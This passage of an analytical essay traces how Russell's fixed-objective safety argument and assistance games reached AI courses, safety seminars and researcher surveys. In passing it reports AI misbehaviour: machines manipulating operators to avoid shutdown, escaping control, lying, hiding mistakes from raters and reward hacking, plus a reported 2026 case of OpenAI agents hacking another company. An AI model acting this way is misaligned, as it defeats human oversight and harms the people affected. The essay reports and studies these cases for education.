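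|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Song, Berkeley, spring 2021 | Introductory | The textbook, fourth edition | No list in the slides | Lectures: new model, off switch, assistance game |
| Intensive course, summer 2021 | Introductory | Required, fourth edition | Parts of most chapters, including 1.1 | Reading: section 1.1 |
| Dragan and Abbeel, Berkeley, autumn 2021 | Introductory | Recommended, no edition named | None | Opening and closing slides: Goodhart's law only |
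| Procaccia, Harvard, autumn 2021 | Introductory | Quoted in slides | No list in the slides | Syllabus: value alignment, under ethics |
| Zhang and colleagues, Rose-Hulman, 2023 or later | Introductory | Not mentioned as a text | None; Russell's essay | Student presentation |
| *Tentative Course Schedule*, ECS 170, autumn 2025 | Introductory | Assigned; numbering fits the fourth edition | All of chapter 1, parts of others | Reading: chapter 1. Not in quiz topics |
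| Jamshidi, South Carolina, spring 2026 | Introductory | Recommended, fourth edition | None | Absent from the opening account of rationality |
| Braun, Lübeck, summer 2021 | Advanced | Source for some slides | None | Lectures: assistance game, off switch |
| UC Berkeley, CS 294, autumn 2021 | Advanced | Not mentioned | None; research papers | Readings and a class |
| Rose-Hulman, autumn 2024 | Advanced | Not mentioned | None; Russell's essay | Slides: assistance game, off switch, wireheading |
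| Stanford University, reinforcement learning | Advanced | Not mentioned | None | One slide on value alignment |

This is a convenience sample of courses whose materials are on the public web. Ten of the eleven are American and three are at Berkeley, where Russell works, so the sample cannot support an estimate for the 1,500 universities that use the book. A search for assistance games is also more likely to find courses that teach them than courses that don't, which particularly affects the advanced courses.

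A missing entry is weak evidence that a course left something out, because slides omit what the teacher says aloud, schedules change during the term, and many courses keep their exams private. The entries that are present are more reliable. They show that two introductory courses assigned the argument in chapter 1, one lectured on the mathematics, and a second at least included value alignment in its syllabus. In a third, students presented Russell's essay to each other. None of these materials contains a graded question about assistance games or deference.

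### Why teachers leave it out

Few teachers explain publicly why they skip a particular section of a textbook, but Margaret Fleck, who taught the autumn AI course at Illinois from 2018 to 2021, explained why she moved away from the whole book. On her teaching page, *Artificial Intelligence*, she calls it the dominant textbook but "much too long for our typical student". Reading the whole fourth edition in a 14-week term would mean about 81 pages a week. She also says the book focuses too much on logic-based methods. Her students ranged from people who had just finished a data structures course to master's students, so she started using readings from other sources.

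Fleck's complaint is not about assistance games, but it affects whether students read about them. A teacher who drops the book because of its chapters on logic also drops chapter 1 and its argument that the whole field has the wrong foundation. The short readings that replace the book are likely to cover one technique each, and that argument does not fit naturally into a reading about search or neural networks.

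Another reason is that many teachers build their lectures from other people's slides instead of from the book. Klein and Abbeel put their CS 188 materials online for anyone to use, and Jamshidi's slides credit them. In *Introduction*, Jamshidi (2026) recommends the fourth edition but warns, as Dragan and Abbeel did, that it is not a course textbook and that the lectures may not follow it. His definition of rationality also matches theirs word for word, including the phrase "pre-defined goals".

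He illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its goal is to minimise the dust in a room, its utility function gives higher values to cleaner rooms, and it takes the path that should leave the room cleanest. The example follows the textbook's old advice to score the state of the room instead of the amount of dirt collected. He does not warn that the goal itself might be wrong, although a capable robot with this goal would have a reason to keep people out of the room, since they bring in dust.

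Jamshidi had updated other parts of the lecture, adding slides on large language models and generative AI and a brief mention of ethics, fairness and explainability. He also kept a well-known demonstration in which a tiny change to a photograph makes a program misclassify a pig as an airliner. The course therefore discusses some ways AI can fail, but it keeps the definition of success from the older slides, even though it recommends the new edition. Jamshidi told students that he planned only minor updates to the lectures and that the syllabus would stay largely the same. This is a sensible policy for a busy teacher, but it can keep an older edition's definition in use after a new edition has replaced it.

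The textbook also offers little help with assessment, because the public exercise bank has no problems on the new material. Large courses depend on assignments that a computer can mark. Fleck used automated grading because of the size of her class, and Dragan and Abbeel used it for their programming projects and part of the homework. Marking 350 essays on whether fixed objectives are dangerous would take a lot of staff time.

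This explains why exams omit the safety argument better than it explains why they omit the mathematics. The off-switch calculation produces a number that a program can check, and it requires only expected utility, which nearly every introductory course already teaches. Russell and Song fitted their worked example on a single slide. A teacher could turn it into a homework problem by changing the −40 to +60 range and asking when the robot should wait, then adding a person who sometimes gives the wrong answer.

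## How far the safety argument spread

Russell presents the assistance game as the remedy for the danger of powerful machines with fixed objectives, but people can accept his safety argument without adopting the assistance game, or the reverse. Someone who agrees about the danger may prefer another remedy, such as slower development or closer monitoring. Assistance games may also interest someone who wants a robot that helps well in the kitchen and has no opinion about superintelligence. Since 2020, some teachers and researchers have adopted both the safety argument and the assistance game, while others have adopted only one or neither.

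### The game and the argument apart

Assistance games appear without the safety argument mainly in research. The hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues does not depend on any claim that machines are dangerous, and readers can follow the later papers on faster algorithms without one too. In teaching, the paperclip game could introduce assistance games without the safety argument, since it has no off switch, but the 2021 intensive summer course and ECS 170 both left out the chapter that contains it.

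The safety argument is easier to find without the assistance game. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) repeats Russell's point that a machine with a definite objective will also seek survival and resources, and combines it with Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. The paper came out nine months after the textbook's fourth edition, but it cites *Human Compatible* for this argument.

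According to *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), which appeared in the same month as the fourth edition, the alignment problem "has not taken root in the minds of practitioners". The paper also claims that, whatever people do, a very advanced machine will manipulate its operator into not pressing the stop button. The off-switch paper had proposed a way around this problem four years earlier.

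A more recent case is Danilo Freire's introduction to AI applications at Emory University. His *Long-term Safety, Alignment, and Future of AI* summarises Russell's TED talk on one slide as a call for machines to be uncertain about objectives, defer to people, allow people to switch them off, and learn objectives instead of having them programmed in. The slide does not include a game, a calculation or the conditions under which uncertainty leads to deference. Freire cites the textbook as a reason to trust Russell, who "literally wrote the most-used AI textbook", so when he says there is a problem "it is worth paying attention."

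One part of the argument is different on this slide. Under the line about the coffee, Freire writes that AI should value human control because control is instrumentally useful for its actual goals. Russell uses the line to make the opposite point, that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to escape human control. A student who had worked through the hotel example would probably notice the difference.

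Assistance games and the safety argument usually appeared together in courses taught by someone who had helped invent them, such as Russell and Song's version of CS 188 at Berkeley. Braun's planning course in Lübeck is the main exception. Dragan and Abbeel's version of CS 188 and Jamshidi's opening lecture in South Carolina include neither.

### Courses devoted to AI safety

Universities now also teach AI safety as a separate subject. These courses have time to cover assistance games, so whether they do is a better test of how important specialists think the topic is. The American courses described here usually start with language models.

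On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Princeton seminar on large language models held a session on alignment. In *AI Alignment and LLMs*, Wood-Thomas (2022) traced the subject from books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to experiments on toy systems, and then to language models, which had become central to the experimental work in about four years. The slides defined alignment as how to create an agent that behaves in accordance with what a human wants, which would also fit an assistance game.

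The argument's examples of badly worded wishes do not fit OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained to predict text and continued whatever kind of text it was given. When people asked it for a great investment with no risk at all, its answer depended on the text before the question. It recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrency after text in the style of a conspiracy theory, and buying a house after text in the style of a blog post.

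Wood-Thomas divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means giving a system the right objective, and inner alignment means making sure that training produces a system that pursues it. Russell's argument is about the outer problem. The inner problem does not arise in an assistance game, because the robot maximises its expected reward by assumption. A researcher who thinks the inner problem is harder therefore has a reasonable case for setting assistance games aside. This may be a better explanation than ignorance for their small place in courses about language models.

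#### One reading among eighteen

Of recent safety courses, a graduate seminar that Peter Henderson taught at Princeton in spring 2025 comes closest to covering both halves. Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025) lists 18 suggested readings for the class session on specifying rewards, including the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Most of the others are about training on human feedback, systems that exploit badly specified rewards, or goals that fail to carry over to new situations.

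Henderson ran the classes as debates. One student presented a paper, two defended it and two attacked it, and the rest of the class scored it before and after the debate. This format suits assistance games, which have good arguments on both sides. But the class held only two panels a week, each on one or two papers, so it could not debate most of the 18 readings, and a student could finish the course without reading the 2016 paper.

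Some other work from Russell's circle also appeared in the course. A later class included a paper by Carroll, Russell, Dragan and others on reward functions that change and that an AI system can influence. The 2016 game avoids this problem by assuming that preferences don't change. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who later co-wrote the paper on solving assistance games in one round, gave a guest lecture in March. The suggested reading was his paper on filters that stop autonomous systems from taking unsafe actions.

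Boaz Barak taught a graduate safety course at Harvard, *CS 2881R*, in autumn 2025 while working at OpenAI, which he disclosed on the course page as a potential conflict of interest. The second class was on how developers train modern language models, with five papers to read beforehand. The schedule includes neither the 2016 paper nor the textbook. The closest item is *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and others, listed for a class on scheming and reward hacking. That paper treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, so students who chose to read it would meet the central idea of an assistance game without the name.

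Barak's students also presented an experiment at each class, such as one showing that impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie. A group can run an experiment like this on an existing language model in a few weeks. No assistance game of comparable interest existed until Laidlaw and colleagues published their house-building game in 2025, and that game needed a new algorithm. Teachers who want students to do experiments therefore have a practical reason to prefer language models.

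#### Preferences without Russell

Safety courses teach the question Russell started from, which is how a machine can learn what people want. Stanford's (2024) schedule for CS 120, an AI safety course, lists lectures on reward functions and on encoding human preferences in the second week. Weekly quizzes cover the lectures and the required readings, which are mostly technical research papers. Students are therefore graded on alignment, which was rare in the introductory courses.

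In a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026) presents Russell's answer, that a machine should satisfy people's preferences, as one of four options. An aligned agent might do what the user intends, what she prefers, what is in her interest, or what is morally right. Hu asks students to imagine that everybody has a personal agent that buys concert tickets at the best price. Each agent does what its owner wants, but together they push up the price and give an advantage to whoever has the fastest agent. Russell raised a similar problem with Robbie and Harriet, but in Hu's example the harm comes from many loyal agents acting at once.

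Hu names inverse reinforcement learning and training on human feedback as ways to teach a machine morality by example, then points out that with any such method the examples may not cover every situation. A self-driving car that learns from human drivers, for instance, may never see anyone deal with a deadly brake failure. The assistance game has the same problem, because a robot that watches behaviour can only guess at preferences that people have never had a chance to act on.

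Another Stanford lecture, Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment*, gives students three possible instructions for a powerful machine: maximise everyone's well-being, make the worst-off as well-off as possible, or bring about the world that most people most want. Students then play a game in which a red team looks for disastrous ways to carry out the instruction, and a blue team rewrites it to rule them out. For example, the red team could have the machine satisfy the third instruction by changing what people want. The game teaches the King Midas problem efficiently, and students who play it a few times will probably doubt that any wording is safe.

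Moore and Gottlieb then cover the objections that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues raised against using preferences as the target at all. None of the eleven works in the reference list is by Russell, although Carroll was a graduate student at Russell's centre. Their students therefore encounter a criticism of the preference-based approach without Russell's version of that approach.

All these courses are at three wealthy American universities, and teaching elsewhere may be quite different, as Braun's course in Lübeck was. But safety courses are most visible at these universities, and other teachers often borrow from them.

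### How training on human feedback compares

Since training on human feedback takes up so much of these courses, it matters how far it already does what Russell asked for. Freire describes the method in three steps. People rank a system's answers, developers train a second model to predict the rankings, and they then optimise the system to score well with that model. The second model is called a reward model, and it usually assumes that people choose between two answers A and B according to the rule

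P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

where *r* is the score. If 73% of people prefer A, its score is about 1 higher than B's.

Much of this is familiar from assistance games. Nobody writes down the objective, the machine learns about it only from what people do, and the rule for human error is the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for a person who sometimes presses the off switch by mistake. One could reasonably describe the training phase as inverse reinforcement learning with rankings instead of demonstrations.

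The difference comes at the end of training, when the developers optimise the system against a single reward model as if it were correct. In Russell's terms, this is still the standard model, with a learned objective instead of a written one. The machine has no remaining uncertainty about θ that could make it stop and ask.

Suppose an assistant can tidy a folder by deleting old files. This is worth +10 to 90% of people and −500 to the other 10%, who lose something they needed. On average, deleting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −41. But if each person is asked only which option they prefer, 90% choose deletion, and the rule above scores it ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than leaving the files alone. The comparisons record how many people object but not how strongly, so a system that maximises the score deletes the files. A robot in an assistance game would consider both possibilities and ask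 first, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

Chatbots often ask before they delete things, perhaps because raters preferred answers that asked or because developers added a rule. This habit is useful, but it comes from training and is not guaranteed to appear in situations the raters never saw. The robot in an assistance game asks because it calculates that asking is worth more than acting, so the behaviour should carry over to new cases if its beliefs about people are sound.

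The 2016 paper proved that a robot that can learn nothing more about the reward should act on its average estimate. Training on human feedback in effect treats a system as if it has nothing more to learn once it is in use, even though users keep sending it messages. A language model does use those messages to work out what the user wants, because answers that fit the request scored well in training. But it doesn't treat them as evidence against its own reward model.

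Wood-Thomas, who called human feedback "just a first step", also warned about optimising for what looks good instead of what is good. People who judge answers can miss mistakes, and a system trained to win their approval may learn to hide its mistakes. An assistance game can at least represent this problem in its model of human error, though the designer still has to specify that model correctly.

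The approach might also help with tasks that people can neither do nor judge. Wood-Thomas gave the example of medical advice better than a doctor's. A patient can't rank two treatments that no doctor understands, but she has preferences about pain, risk and living longer. A robot that knew those preferences could in principle judge the treatments for her. Nobody has built such a robot, and it would need to be right about medicine as well as her preferences.

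### What researchers said about Russell's argument

The research organisation AI Impacts has asked AI researchers directly about Russell's argument. According to its *FAQ*, Katja Grace led its surveys of the field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to those of the two earlier rounds, so the answers are roughly comparable.

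The surveys give respondents a summary of the argument, taken from a piece Russell wrote in 2014 for an online discussion called "The Myth of AI". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results, summarizes the argument as the claim that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents then say whether the argument points at an important problem, and how valuable it is to work on that problem today and how hard it is, both compared with other problems in AI.

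In 2016 the answers to the first question ran from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers to the other two in full:

| Compared with other problems in AI, 2016 | Much less | Less | About the same | More | Much more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of working on it now | 22% | 41% | 28% | 7% | 1.4% |
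| Difficulty | 7% | 19% | 42% | 23% | 10% |

Of the researchers surveyed, 63% thought other problems were a better use of time than the safety problem, and about 8% thought the opposite. A third thought the safety problem was harder than most.

When 2,778 researchers took part in the survey in October 2023, 41% called the problem "very important" and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. The share who thought it harder or much harder than other problems had risen from 33% to 57%. But respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

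This looks odd, since most people would expect an important and unsolved problem to be worth working on. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a LessWrong post on the results, says of the 41% figure that it "seems crazy" not to rank the problem among the most important. A reader replied that having "a reasonable attack" on a problem is what makes it important, whatever the consequences.

If that reply is right, the survey is good evidence that the two halves of the argument did not spread together, because respondents read about the danger but got no method for dealing with it. The assistance game is meant to be such a method, so researchers who knew it and believed in it should have rated the work as more valuable than before. But some may have known the game and decided that it wouldn't work, as Carey and others did.

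The survey measured how persuasive respondents found a short summary of the argument, not how many researchers had already heard it. They had all just read the summary, which gave a version of the argument older than both the assistance game and the fourth edition.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives no figures for the question about Russell's argument. The closest item it reports covers worrying developments over the next thirty years. Powerful AI with badly set goals was a substantial or extreme concern for 46% of researchers, compared with 83% for the spread of false information such as deepfakes and 77% for the large-scale manipulation of public opinion. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

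The researchers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people they had invited by mistake. Only about 10% of those invited replied, so people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. Staff at the leading AI companies, on the other hand, are probably under-represented, because their employers are publishing less and less. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Both results can be true, because a person may put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something else.

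Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), concerns safety concepts and why experts disagree about them. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Its key terms include AI alignment, scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that machines should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and had more time to think). Moore and Gottlieb also teach coherent extrapolated volition, which comes from Yudkowsky's work in 2004, not from the textbook.

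One sceptical expert wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought that companies using AI unethically were a more pressing risk than evil machines, and a third objected to the focus on rogue AI over slow damage to society, such as growing inequality. The first expert rejected the starting point of Russell's argument, and the other two disagreed about priorities, much as Dihal did. None of them objected to Russell's remedy, so better teaching of assistance games would not change their minds.

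### Other causes of concern

Researchers became more worried about advanced AI after the fourth edition came out, but the timing doesn't suggest the book was the cause. The dates below, from Portfolio, are the years by which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The risk figures are medians. For 2016 and 2022, they are the chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. For the last two rounds, they are the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

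| Survey | Machines better at every task by | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

Russell published *Human Compatible* and the fourth edition between the first two survey rounds, but answers barely changed. *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that the 2022 round surveyed people who had published at two conferences in 2021. By the time they answered, both books had been out for more than two years. In the next round, after the release of ChatGPT, the expected date came forward by 12 years. The samples and questions also changed, and because people answer in round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them have changed their minds. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if researchers were reacting to what machines could do.

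Russell and the staff of his centre, CHAI, saw events the same way. Their 2022–23 progress report called the release of ChatGPT "a turning point" that moved the promise and dangers of AI out of hypothetical debate and into mainstream discussion. They credited ChatGPT with this change even though they had an incentive to credit the centre's own work.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* came next. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic were among the signatories in mid-2023. The statement contains no argument, so people who disagree about why AI is dangerous or what to do about it could all sign it. It may have spread further than Russell's argument for that reason.

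The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

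The OpenAI incident resembles the chess example in the fourth edition's first chapter, where a machine hijacks extra computing power because winning is its only objective. The newspaper explains the danger in nearly the same way, saying that people set the goals and AI systems may do dangerous or illegal things in pursuing them. A reader could learn the core of Russell's argument from such a story without hearing of him, but would learn nothing about the assistance game.

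The people giving the warnings also came to the subject by routes other than the textbook. Christiano is the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which Princeton and Harvard both assign. Hubinger is the first author of a 2019 paper on the Princeton list about the risks of learned optimisation, the problem Wood-Thomas called inner alignment. Neither paper depends on the textbook, although both researchers may well have known the book.

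The incidents have not clearly changed the minds of researchers in general. In the December 2024 survey, 34% said slower global development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, the same share as preferred faster development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow down the most advanced systems, though nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The two polls asked different questions, and the small sample in the second gives it a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

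Published opinion on the subject now also influences later opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts extinction question. The 10% matches the median answer from human researchers in December 2024, but the paper warns that the models are probably repeating published polls from their training data. Surveyed researchers read the same polls, and some of them presumably answered the next one.

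### Did the textbook make a difference?

Most of this evidence supports the sceptical view. The surveys summarise a 2014 article, and the paper on value alignment cites the popular book. Safety courses assign research papers, and the safety researchers who made headlines in 2026 had spent years on problems that the textbook barely covers. Concern rose after ChatGPT, and the most prominent critics of the AI companies used to work for them.

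A defender of the book could fairly answer that the surveys came too early to measure its influence. The December 2024 survey covered people who had published at leading venues in 2023. Most of those who took an introductory course would have done so before the fourth edition existed. A student who read its first chapter as a second-year undergraduate in 2021 would typically finish a doctorate near the end of the decade. The same timing also means that the book cannot have caused much of the rise in concern so far.

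The defender's better argument is that the textbook gave Russell standing. He has been co-author of the leading textbook since 1995, and people who want to show that the worry is respectable mention this, as Freire did. It surely helped him get a hearing outside universities as well. In the year to May 2023 he met officials and legislators in Britain, France, Singapore, the United States and elsewhere. According to the CHAI report, he was instrumental in having social media recommendation systems put in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. Those systems were his main example of a wrong objective, and he didn't need the assistance game to obtain closer regulation of them. He would have had the same standing if the fourth edition had left the game out.

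One rough way to isolate the effect of the 2020 text is to suppose that Russell and Norvig had reprinted their 2009 pages on risk. AI Impacts would have asked the same questions, and Princeton and Harvard could have assigned the same papers. Russell would probably still have taught the off switch at Berkeley, since he had the slides. But the first reading for the intensive summer course in 2021 and for ECS 170 in 2025 would not have mentioned self-driving cars that never leave the garage or chess programs that blackmail their opponents. For students who take a single AI course, the textbook may be the only place where they are required to read the argument.
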